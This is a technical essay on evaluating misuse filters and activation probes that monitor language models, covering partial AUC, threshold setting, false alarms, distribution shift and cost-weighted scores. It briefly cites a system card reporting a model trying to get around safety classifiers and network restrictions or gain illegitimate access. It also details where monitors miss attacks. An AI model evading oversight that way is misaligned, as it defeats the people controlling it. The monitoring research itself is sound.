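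Partial AUCs over different ranges are hard to compare, since a monitor that guesses at random scores 0.005 for FPRs from 0 to 1% and 0.05 for FPRs from 0 to 10%. The software package *pROC* can rescale them so that random guessing always scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. On that scale, A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.80 for FPRs up to 5%.

Partial AUC may also fail to detect a real difference, because it uses only part of the data. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes a comparison of CT scans read with and without the patient's clinical history. The two ROC curves differed significantly at an FPR of 10%, but their partial AUCs over FPRs from 0 to 10% did not.

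### How many harmless cases does it take to set a threshold?

An operator doesn't know the true ROC curve and has to choose the threshold using a sample of harmless cases. To keep the false positive rate (FPR) within a 5% limit, the obvious method is to take the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the sample exceeds. This method exceeds the limit about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and set a threshold this way on each. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the FPR over five parts of the sample, did no better.

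Tong and colleagues therefore choose a stricter threshold that has only a small chance of exceeding the budget. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies the same idea to monitors of language models. The simplest version uses the highest score among m independent harmless cases as the threshold and raises an alarm only above it. The true FPR can exceed 5% only if all m cases happened to fall outside the top-scoring 5% of harmless cases. The chance of that is 0.95ᵐ, so for 95% confidence

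0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The operator needs at least 59 harmless cases. With fewer, no observed score is high enough to certify the budget. Stricter budgets take many more:

| FPR to certify with 95% confidence | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimums, and a threshold based on few cases is usually much stricter than it needs to be. With 59 harmless cases, the true FPR averages 1/60, or 1.7%. Monitor A catches only 30% of harmful cases at that FPR, compared with 90% at 5%. More data reduces this loss. With 372 harmless cases, the rule can set the threshold at the twelfth-highest score, and the true FPR averages 3.2%.

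The certificate covers only false alarms and does not guarantee that the monitor will catch anything. It also assumes that the harmless cases in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the sample.

### Ten chances to raise a false alarm

An agent's task may involve many steps, and a monitor that scores each one has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the FPR per step is 5% and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is

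1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

If a monitor has a 5% false positive rate per step and its false alarms are independent, it will interrupt 64% of harmless 20-step tasks. The share is lower if false alarms tend to occur in the same tasks. Without knowing how the alarms are distributed, we can only say that the monitor will interrupt between 5% and 50% of harmless ten-step tasks. Two monitors with the same AUC and per-step false positive rate can therefore interrupt very different shares of harmless tasks.

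If false alarms are independent, an operator who wants them in no more than 5% of ten-step tasks needs an FPR of about 0.5% per step. At that FPR, monitor A has a TPR of 9% and monitor B has a TPR of 60%. If the harm shows in just one step, these are also the shares of harmful tasks they catch. A would catch more if the harm showed in several steps, because it would have several chances to detect it.

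Steps in the same task are not independent, so Gao takes the highest score from each harmless task and sets the threshold using those maximums. The minimum of 59 then applies to tasks rather than steps, so a thousand steps from 20 tasks count as 20 cases.

### An audit of four monitoring problems

Gao applied these rules to probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The audit covers four prediction problems:

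- whether a user's input concerns a high-stakes situation
- whether a model is about to refuse a request
- whether an agent that has just read a planted instruction in a tool's output will carry it out
- whether a browser agent will fail at its task

For each problem, Gao compared a monitor using only visible information such as text, one using activations, and one combining the two. Gao fixed the thresholds before the test, with 95% confidence for budgets of 5% and 10%. The table shows the resulting false positive rates (FPRs) and true positive rates (TPRs).

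| Problem | Monitor | AUC | 5% budget: FPR, TPR | 10% budget: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | joint | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusal | joint | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| Planted instruction | activations at the last token | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| Planted instruction | activations averaged over the request | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
| Browser task failure | activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

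The monitor for high-stakes inputs had an AUC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of them at the 5% false positive rate (FPR) budget. This was partly because Gao had only 69 harmless cases for setting the threshold, which made it so strict that the actual FPR was 0.7%. At the 10% budget, the monitor caught 74% with an actual FPR of 2.3%, so it would have caught at least 74% at an actual FPR of 5%.

A strict threshold explains less of the result for refusals, of which Gao had 372. Removing the safety margin from the 5% threshold would have raised the activation monitor's TPR only from 72% to 75%. Most of the refusals it missed ranked too low to be caught even without the margin.

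For planted instructions, the monitor that averaged activations had an AUC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat because the AUC compares single attempts, while detections are counted by case. Each case consists of up to ten attempts at the same task, and the threshold had to exceed the highest score among a case's safe attempts. In a follow-up analysis with one attempt per case, the joint monitor detected 2 of 14 positive cases at the 5% budget, compared with 1 of 38 with up to ten attempts per case.

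With the 10% budget, the monitors instead raised too many false alarms. On test cases, the last-token monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases with safe attempts (18.7%), and the joint monitor in 15 (20%). The text-only monitor also reached 20%, so activations were not the cause. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. A certified threshold can therefore well exceed its false-alarm budget when the cases change, even if the software stays the same.

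For browser tasks, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm, so its FPR of zero is not evidence that it works well.

Gao also found a case where relying on AUC would have meant choosing the wrong training method. Training the refusal monitor to maximize partial AUC for FPRs from 0 to 10% lowered its AUC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the 10% budget, its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This evidence is only exploratory, because Gao had already seen the test results. A similar attempt aimed at the 5% budget lowered TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%.

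In the audit, adding activations to the text-only monitor raised TPR at the 5% budget from 38% to 64% for high-stakes inputs and from 61% to 72% for refusals, so activation monitors can still be useful. The four problems are not a random sample, so the audit can't be used to estimate how often monitors fail. The planted-instruction test used one 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of attack, and it had 38 positive cases, below Gao's preset minimum of 40. With so few cases, detecting none is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

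### Reasoning can raise accuracy and lower detection

Letting a language model reason before giving a verdict can improve its average performance but make it worse at low FPRs. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) compared models with and without written reasoning on two tasks, detecting unsafe text and detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, by up to 11% in models trained for the task. But for a safety classifier based on Llama-3-8B, it lowered TPR from 40.0% to 13.8% at an FPR of 1%.

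This problem was not apparent at the default threshold of 0.5, where the reasoning classifier had a TPR of 76.9%, but its FPR there was 15.3%. On XSTest, one of the nine test sets, it caught 97.4% of unsafe responses at the default threshold and none at an FPR of 1%.

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. They stopped the model's reasoning after each word and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one safe input, that probability rose from 9% to 99% by the end. The average for harmless texts that the model wrongly flagged also rose steadily.

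The lower TPR comes from harmless texts that score as high as most unsafe texts. Overconfidence alone can't explain it, because making scores more extreme without changing their order leaves the ROC curve unchanged. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier makes the same error whether it gives a harmless text 0.6 or 0.99. Under a strict limit on false positives, a harmless text at 0.99 forces the operator to raise the threshold so far that the monitor misses many unsafe texts.

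Reasoning raised the AUC of Lynx-8B, a detector of unsupported answers, but lowered its TPR at FPRs below 1%. The ROC curves with and without reasoning cross, as those of monitors A and B do. An evaluator using AUC would pick the version with reasoning, which catches fewer unsupported answers when the FPR must stay below 1%.

The size of the effect varied a lot between models. For unsafe text at an FPR of 1%, reasoning lowered the average TPR from 21.7% to 3.5% for Llama-3-1B, but only from 32.6% to 30.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. But on CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised the TPR of QwQ-32B from 26.6% to 70.6%, and averaging the scores from both modes raised it to 79.2%.

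Asking a model to state its confidence as a number worked even worse at strict FPR limits. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B's answer-token probabilities gave an average TPR of 30.6% at an FPR of 1%, while its stated confidence gave only 10.0%. The two kinds of score ranked texts similarly overall, with an average correlation above 0.8. But a model tends to state only a few different numbers, which leaves many texts tied at the highest one. If more than 1% of harmless texts share that number, no threshold can flag any unsafe text and keep the FPR within 1%.

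Chegini and colleagues tested a limited set of models and kept the prompt format fixed in most experiments, but prompts can affect the results. With reasoning on, telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its TPR on one dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%. Unlike recalibration, a new prompt can change the order of the scores, so it can improve the ROC curve.

### Thresholds can fail on new traffic

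A threshold that meets its budget on test prompts may not do so with real users. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on 200 curated instructions and then applied them to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. With MTK, a detector that reads a language model's internal activations, the FPR rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model:

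| Language model | FPR on real-user prompts |
|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 11.6% |
| Llama-2 | 23.6% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% |

Some of the excess could be due to chance, since 200 prompts is a small sample. But Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance would rarely push the FPR above about 9%, and all four results are higher. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real-user prompts produced fewer false alarms, so the main problem was the kind of prompt rather than the number. Curated instructions received lower scores than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low.

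An operator who sees this happen can raise the threshold until the FPR is back at 5%, but the monitor will then catch a smaller share of harmful prompts than it did in the original test.

Sometimes the ranking fails too, and then no threshold works well. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested software that looks for unusual events in surveillance video. The average AUC was 0.70 when the training and test footage came from the same dataset, but 0.50, no better than chance, when they came from different ones. At a threshold that caught 90% of unusual frames, the software typically raised about 32,000 false alarms an hour on footage from a new dataset, out of at most 36,000 frames, and about 26,000 on footage from the dataset it was trained on. Rashidi counts every frame separately, so an operator who merged consecutive alarms would face fewer interruptions,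 but the number of interruptions can't be calculated from an AUC of 0.70.

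## How should misuse filters and monitors be evaluated?

Which of the two monitors from the previous section is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose each checks a million requests, 100 of them harmful. Monitor A (TPR 90%, FPR 5%) misses 10 harmful requests and raises about 50,000 false alarms. Monitor B (TPR 60%, FPR 0.1%) misses 40 and raises about 1,000. The table gives the weighted total of errors for each monitor, counting each false alarm as one unit.

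| A miss costs as much as | A | B | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 51,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 60,000 | 41,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 false alarms | 150,000 | 401,000 | 1,000,000 |

Monitors A and B are equally good when one miss is as bad as about 1,600 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as fewer than about 560 false alarms, using A is worse than having no monitor. A's AUC is 0.925 in every row, and B's is 0.80.

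An evaluation that starts from these costs has six steps:

1. State what happens after an alarm, and whether an alarm counts per message, per conversation or per task.
2. Estimate how common harm will be, and give a range for the number of false alarms that one miss is worth.
3. Set the thresholds on one set of labelled data and test them on another.
4. Report the TPR and the FPR that the thresholds actually produced, with intervals.
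5. Report a proper score for the relevant range of costs, its calibration and discrimination parts, and a reliability diagram for the same range.
6. Give AUC as a secondary measure.

### What does an alarm lead to?

A false alarm does more harm when it blocks a customer than when it only triggers a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a first classifier that uses little computation passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one instead of refusing them. The first stage can therefore flag more traffic without causing too many refusals. Together with other improvements, this design made the system about as robust as a single strong classifier while adding 5.4 times less computation.

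The same change can reverse the choice between A and B. If a second check is a tenth as bad as a wrongful refusal, a miss as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals is as bad as 10,000 second checks. A is then the better first stage, provided the second stage recognizes the harmful requests it receives.

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) match metrics to decisions by asking whether the operator decides each case on its own merits or flags a fixed number of cases, and whether the operator knows the threshold when choosing the model.

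| | Each case on its own | Fixed number of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold known | net benefit | precision or recall among the top k |
| Threshold uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUC, area under the precision-recall curve |

Net benefit is the share of cases that are true positives, minus the share that are false positives after converting these to the value of a true positive:

net benefit = TPR × π − FPR × (1 − π) × c / (1 − c)

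Here π is the prevalence and c / (1 − c) is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, B's net benefit per million requests is 60 − 1 = 59 and A's is 90 − 50 = 40. Accuracy gives the same ranking as net benefit when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which is rarely true of misuse.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues consider independent decisions with an uncertain threshold the most common situation, and a filter that blocks requests automatically fits that description. A team that can read 1,000 conversations a day belongs in the right-hand column. An operator with a limit on false alarms roughly belongs there too, because when harm is rare, limiting the FPR is practically the same as limiting the share of traffic flagged. AUC suits that column only if the number of flags could be anything from none to all, and no review team is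 in that situation.

### What counts as one alarm?

Reflection AI built a probe to detect hacking misuse from the internal activations of its Beam model. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) compare the probe with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that reads the text. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. They split every conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation.

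| Results on the test set | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe's lead over Kimi K3 shrinks from 20 percentage points on chunks to 1.5 on conversations. A harmful conversation contained about nine harmful chunks on average, and catching one is enough to catch the conversation. Part of the lead on chunks also comes from flagging more harmless ones, but the probe also had a higher partial AUC on chunks for FPRs up to 10% (0.884 against 0.781). The probe is clearly better for an operator who wants to stop one harmful answer and let the rest of the conversation continue. An operator who reviews whole conversations gains little from it at this budget, but at a budget of 1% the probe caught 80% of harmful conversations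 and Kimi K3 caught 65%.

The choice of unit also affects which training method looks best. In three matched comparisons, probes trained on chunk labels were better at finding harmful chunks, while probes trained on one label per conversation were better at finding harmful conversations.

Timing matters if the monitor is supposed to prevent harm. Among the 2,828 harmful conversations, the probe's first alarm came before or during the first harmful chunk in 1,865, came later in 795, and never came in 168. The detection rate is 94% if any alarm counts, but 66% if the alarm must come by the end of the first harmful chunk.

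For deliberate attacks, the attacker's goal may be a better unit of measurement than the attempt, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that an automated attacker had made on Beam. With the probe, the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, down from 77 without the probe. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so one that adapted to it might do better.

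A language model labelled both the training and test data, leaving out chunks for which it did not reach a definite answer. The detection rates therefore measure agreement with that model on the clearer cases.

### Which false positive rate did the threshold actually produce?

A threshold set for a false positive rate of 5% can produce a very different rate on other traffic. The table shows how often Reflection AI's probe flagged harmless conversations from different sources, using the same thresholds throughout.

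| Source of harmless conversations | Flagged | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% | 0.13 |
| Synthetic conversations | 2.5% | 0.7 |
| Deployment data | 6.9% | 0.6 |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.6% | 2.3 |
| Gray Swan, a security company | 19.3% | 8.6 |

The FPR over the whole test set was 5.4%, close to the target, but that figure depends on the mix of sources. An operator whose customers are mostly security professionals should expect many more false alarms than one who serves ordinary programmers. Reporting the FPR for each source lets readers estimate the rate for their own mix.

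Confidence intervals should reflect how the data were generated. Alfano and colleagues resampled groups of related conversations instead of single ones, because several conversations may stem from the same scenario. Their intervals leave out the uncertainty from training the probe and choosing its thresholds. Resampling also fails when there are no alarms. One language model flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions, which gives a standard error of zero. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, still includes true rates of up to 0.12%, or 1,200 false alarms per million harmless sessions.

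Uncertainty about the TPR can matter just as much. If an evaluator tests monitor B on 100 harmful requests and it catches 60, the 95% interval for its TPR runs from 50% to 69%. If a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the misses in the example of a million requests would add between 31,000 and 50,000 units of loss. That range is about as wide as the difference in loss between the two monitors.

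Tied scores can leave part of a false-positive budget unused. Kimi K3 gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100, so many conversations tied, and lowering the threshold by one point could add a large batch of false alarms. With a budget of 1%, it flagged 23 of the 3,846 harmless validation conversations, while the probe flagged 38, the most the budget allowed. The unused budget does not explain why Kimi K3 caught fewer harmful conversations at that setting, because its FPR on the test set was 1.2%, slightly above the probe's 1.0%. Readers need these realised rates to rule that explanation out.

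An operator could use up the budget by flagging a random share of the tied cases, but attackers can then resend the same request until it passes.

### Why the plain Brier score misleads when harm is rare

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that always reports a probability of zero has a Brier score of 0.0001, which is nearly perfect even though the filter catches nothing. The table compares this filter with calibrated versions of A and B at the same prevalence. Skill is the improvement in Brier score over always forecasting the prevalence, where 0% means no improvement and 100% means a perfect score.

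| Forecast | Brier score × 10,000 | Brier skill | Log loss × 10,000 | Log loss skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1.0000 | −0.01% | infinite | – |
| Always 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0% | 10.2 | 0% |
| Monitor A | 0.9984 | 0.15% | 7.8 | 23% |
| Monitor B | 0.9660 | 3.4% | 6.8 | 34% |

All four Brier scores round to 0.0001. The Brier score is an average loss over all values of c from 0 to 1, and if a miss is more than 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the relevant values make up only a thousandth of that range.

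Hoessly notes that the baseline, a constant forecast equal to the observed prevalence ȳ, has a Brier score of ȳ − ȳ². This score is close to zero whenever positives are very rare or very common. Skill shows that always forecasting zero is worthless, but a low skill does not mean that a monitor is useless. Monitor B has a Brier skill of only 3.4%, yet it catches 60% of the harmful requests while flagging about 1,060 requests per million. Hoessly warns against the same inference in medicine, where even the true probabilities can score close to the baseline if most patients have similar risks. In a simulation of 300 patients with true risks between 0 and 20%, the true probabilities scored worse than the baseline in 6% of runs by chance.

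Log loss separates the four forecasts much more clearly and rules out "always zero". In Hoessly's example, an event has a true probability of 10%. A forecast of zero has an expected Brier score of 0.100 and a forecast of 25% has 0.1125, so the Brier score ranks the forecast of zero higher. Many people would prefer the forecast of 25%, which at least warns them. That forecast also has the better expected log loss, at 0.40 compared with infinity for the forecast of zero. The drawback of log loss is that a single confident mistake can make a model's whole average infinite, as the Korean solar flare forecasts showed.

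The evaluator has to compute any of these scores at the expected prevalence. A had the better Brier score and log loss on a test set where half the cases are harmful, but B has the better scores when only one case in 10,000 is harmful. If A also kept its probabilities from the half-harmful data, its Brier score would be about 0.053, over 500 times worse than always answering zero.

Instead of collecting a million requests, the evaluator can correct the probabilities for the new prevalence and then reweight the test cases. Flores and colleagues, in their paper on clinical priorities, multiply each positive case by π′ / π and each negative one by (1 − π′) / (1 − π), where π is the prevalence in the test set and π′ the expected one. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless test cases and an expected prevalence of one in 10,000, the weights are 0.0002 and 1.9998. One false alarm in the test then represents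 about 2,000 in a million requests, so the sample of harmless cases has to be large. Like the prevalence correction, the reweighting assumes that the mix of requests within each class stays the same.

### Scoring only the thresholds that matter

An operator may not know exactly how many false alarms a miss is worth, but can often give a range. Flores, Schiff and colleagues derive versions of the Brier score and log loss that average the cost only over such a range. If c is equally likely to be anywhere between a and b,

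twice the average cost = 1/(b − a) × [mean of (y − p̃)² − mean of (y − ỹ)²]

To get p̃, the evaluator raises every probability below a to a and lowers every probability above b to b. The outcomes y become ỹ in the same way. (The paper leaves out the factor of two, which doesn't affect comparisons.) If the range is 0.0001 to 0.001, for example, a report of 0.3 becomes 0.001. Anyone with a threshold in that range would flag the case either way. For the same reason, the restricted score is proper but not strictly proper.

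The next table gives the average loss per million requests for two ranges. One unit is roughly the loss from one miss, and the operator flags a request when its calibrated probability exceeds c.

| A miss is worth | No monitor | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 false alarms | 99.5 | 97.7 | 45.2 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 false alarms | 99.9 | 37.5 | 40.5 |

B is far better in the first range, where A is hardly worth using. A is slightly better in the second range, and its lead there grows if the evaluator uses the restricted log loss, which gives equal weight to equal steps in the log-odds of c. The average losses are then 29.5 for A and 40.4 for B. The restricted log loss also stays finite after a confident mistake, because it treats any probability outside the range as if it were at the nearest end.

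Critics of the Brier score in medicine pointed out that it averages over thresholds no doctor would use. Restricting the range of thresholds answers this objection, and can also change which model scores best on real data. Guidelines recommend a preventive breast cancer drug above a certain risk, but disagree on whether that risk should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues compared two regression models with two versions of XGBoost, one of which they had modified to focus on a 2% threshold.

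| Model | AUC | Brier score | Log loss | Log loss, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| Regression with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, modified | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.0123 |

The modified model has the worst Brier score and log loss overall, but its log loss is about 20% lower than the others' in the probability range where doctors make their decisions. Moving the ends of the range slightly did not change this result. This is one dataset, and all four models discriminate poorly, so the result shows that the ranking can reverse but not how often it does. A hospital that used the modified model would also have to make sure that nobody relied on its probabilities outside that range.

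### Finding out what is wrong with the probabilities

A proper score shows which model is better, and its miscalibration and discrimination parts show whether the worse one needs recalibration or a better ranking. Researchers often report ECE and AUC instead, but these have different units, so nobody can say how much AUC makes up for a given ECE. The parts of a proper score have the same units and add up to the total. In the breast cancer data, plain XGBoost had the lowest AUC but a slightly better log loss than the regression models, and splitting the score showed that its much better calibration outweighed its somewhat worse discrimination.

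The reliability diagram should cover the probabilities at which decisions change. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 to 10,000 false alarms, these lie between 0.01% and 0.1%. Probabilities this low are hard to check directly, because even 10,000 requests with a true risk of 0.1% would contain only about ten harmful ones. A half-harmful test set makes the check easier. If one in 10,000 real requests is harmful, the same decisions change at probabilities between 0.50 and 0.91 on that set. If a miss is only as bad as 100 to 1,000 false alarms, the range is 0.91 to 0.99. The operator should worry more about a diagram that departs from the diagonal in the relevant range, even if it looks good on average, than about one with errors near zero.

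Chance alone makes the points stray from the diagonal. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw a band that would contain 90% of the curves from a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Parts of the curve outside the band suggest real miscalibration.

AUC is still worth reporting as a quick check of the ranking that doesn't depend on prevalence, but it shouldn't be the basis for choosing a monitor. Alfano and colleagues also tested their probe on single requests about hacking. Its AUC of 0.962 was higher than those of three language models, but all three had a higher partial AUC for FPRs up to 10%. This is the same pattern as with monitors A and B, but in real data and with much smaller differences.

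### How Google weighted the errors of its Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report on detectors of cyber-attack requests. Their work informed the probes Google now uses in its Gemini models. They combine the error rates from several datasets into one weighted average, with a weight of 5 for a miss rate, 50 for a false positive rate (FPR) on ordinary traffic, and 2 for an FPR on hard negatives, which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They choose each probe's threshold to minimize this average on validation data, then report the same average on test data of a different kind.

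The weights apply to rates, not to numbers of cases, so they do not mean that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. With H harmful and N ordinary requests, one miss adds 5/H to the weighted sum and one false alarm adds 50/N. Leaving the hard negatives aside,

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (5/H) / (50/N) = 0.1 × N/H

At 100 harmful requests in a million, a miss therefore counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. A scores 5 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.05 = 3.0 and B scores 5 × 0.40 + 50 × 0.001 = 2.05, the same ratio as 60,000 to 41,000. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a miss would count as much as only 100 false alarms under the same weights. Developers who use such weights should therefore state the prevalence they assume.

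The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, which led to very high miss rates, so they changed it to 5. With a weight of 5, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash came first, with a weighted error of 2.04%. With a weight of 1, it came eighth, and the probe that ranked seventh at a weight of 5 came first. Flash gives only a yes-or-no answer, so its error rates were the same both times, while the probes' thresholds could be adjusted to suit each weight. The change was reasonable, and they published both sets of results, but it shows why evaluators should choose the range of weights before they see the results.

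A single average can also hide a failure. A standard attention probe ranked third with the weight of 1, even though it missed 92% of attacks placed inside very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues publish the rate for each dataset, which makes such failures visible.

Their intervals for probes and language models measure different sources of uncertainty. They trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. The probe's interval shows how much the result would vary with another 100 starting points. A language model's interval reflects the limited size of the test set. The best probes' results were too close to rank them.

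### What do researchers and developers report?

Few researchers use proper scores to compare classifiers. Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to read 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health) conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for binary classification at ICML and FAccT, where more than half of the papers on that task used it, followed by AUC. At CHIL, AUC was the most common. Fewer than 15% of papers used a proper scoring rule, and at ICML fewer than 5% did. The language model may have misread some papers, but the gap is too large for occasional errors to explain. Many of these researchers train their models with log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, but don't use it to choose between models.

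Convenience may be part of the reason. Flores, Schiff and colleagues released *briertools*, a free Python package that computes the restricted scores, plots cost against threshold, and splits scores into calibration and discrimination components. It works with scikit-learn, so evaluators can add these measures to existing code.

AI developers publish some results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that monitoring caught the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely trying to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure helps with the second step, estimating how common the behaviour is, but it includes only the cases the monitors caught. If they caught 60% of cases, as monitor B does, the true rate could be up to 0.017%.

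OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models of different size and cost, each with safeguards matched to its capabilities. Error rates measured for one model's safeguards may therefore not apply to another's. This concern applies even more clearly to Reflection AI's probe, because it reads the activations of one particular model.

### Does a filter with one fixed threshold need calibrated probabilities?

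Most of this is unnecessary for a filter that applies a single stable rule, as Flores and colleagues concede. A filter that blocks every request with a score above 7.3, for example, needs only the right threshold, and the score need not be a probability. If the best threshold is c, the decisions are right as long as cases scored above c have a risk above c and cases scored below c have a risk below c. Other errors in the scores make no difference. For such a filter, it is enough to know the TPR, the realised FPR and how harmful each error is.

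A fixed threshold also requires the prevalence of misuse to stay stable. Suppose a miss is worth 1,000 false alarms and the filter's probabilities are based on a test set in which half the examples are harmful. If one in 10,000 real cases is misuse, the best threshold for those probabilities is 0.91. It falls to 0.50 if misuse becomes ten times as common and rises to 0.99 if misuse becomes ten times rarer. An operator who expects the prevalence to vary that much needs probabilities that are accurate from 0.50 to 0.99. Otherwise, the operator needs new labelled data to reset the threshold each time the prevalence changes.

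The same problem arises when mistakes do more harm in some cases than in others. Requests for help with phishing emails and with biological weapons, for example, may need very different thresholds. If the filter outputs calibrated probabilities, the operator can calculate each threshold from the harm that false alarms and missed misuse would do. Otherwise, the operator has to measure error rates separately for each kind of misuse, and the most dangerous kinds may have the fewest examples.

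Passing cases to a second reviewer does not always require calibration. Kramár and colleagues trust their probe when its score is very low or very high, and send the cases in between to a language model. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on fewer than 10% of requests gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Gemini alone, although the uncertainty intervals were wide. Such a system has two fixed thresholds, which developers can set by trial on labelled data.

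Calibration becomes necessary when a second reviewer uses the first score as evidence. Suppose a filter calibrated on data in which half the requests are harmful gives a request a score of 0.9. If only one in 10,000 requests is actually harmful, that score means a 0.09% risk. If a second, independent check then finds something 100 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones, the correct probability of harm rises to 8.3%. A reviewer who treated 0.9 as the actual probability would calculate 99.9% and might ban an innocent customer. Averaging the scores of several monitors can cause a similar error, because a monitor with exaggerated probabilities has too much influence on the result.

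People may also read a score as a probability even if its developers never meant it as one. An analyst who sees "0.99" next to a customer's name will probably assume that the customer is almost certainly guilty, when at this prevalence the probability is about 1%. A developer who doesn't want to calibrate the scores can avoid this by showing analysts only whether the filter raised an alarm and what share of past alarms were correct.
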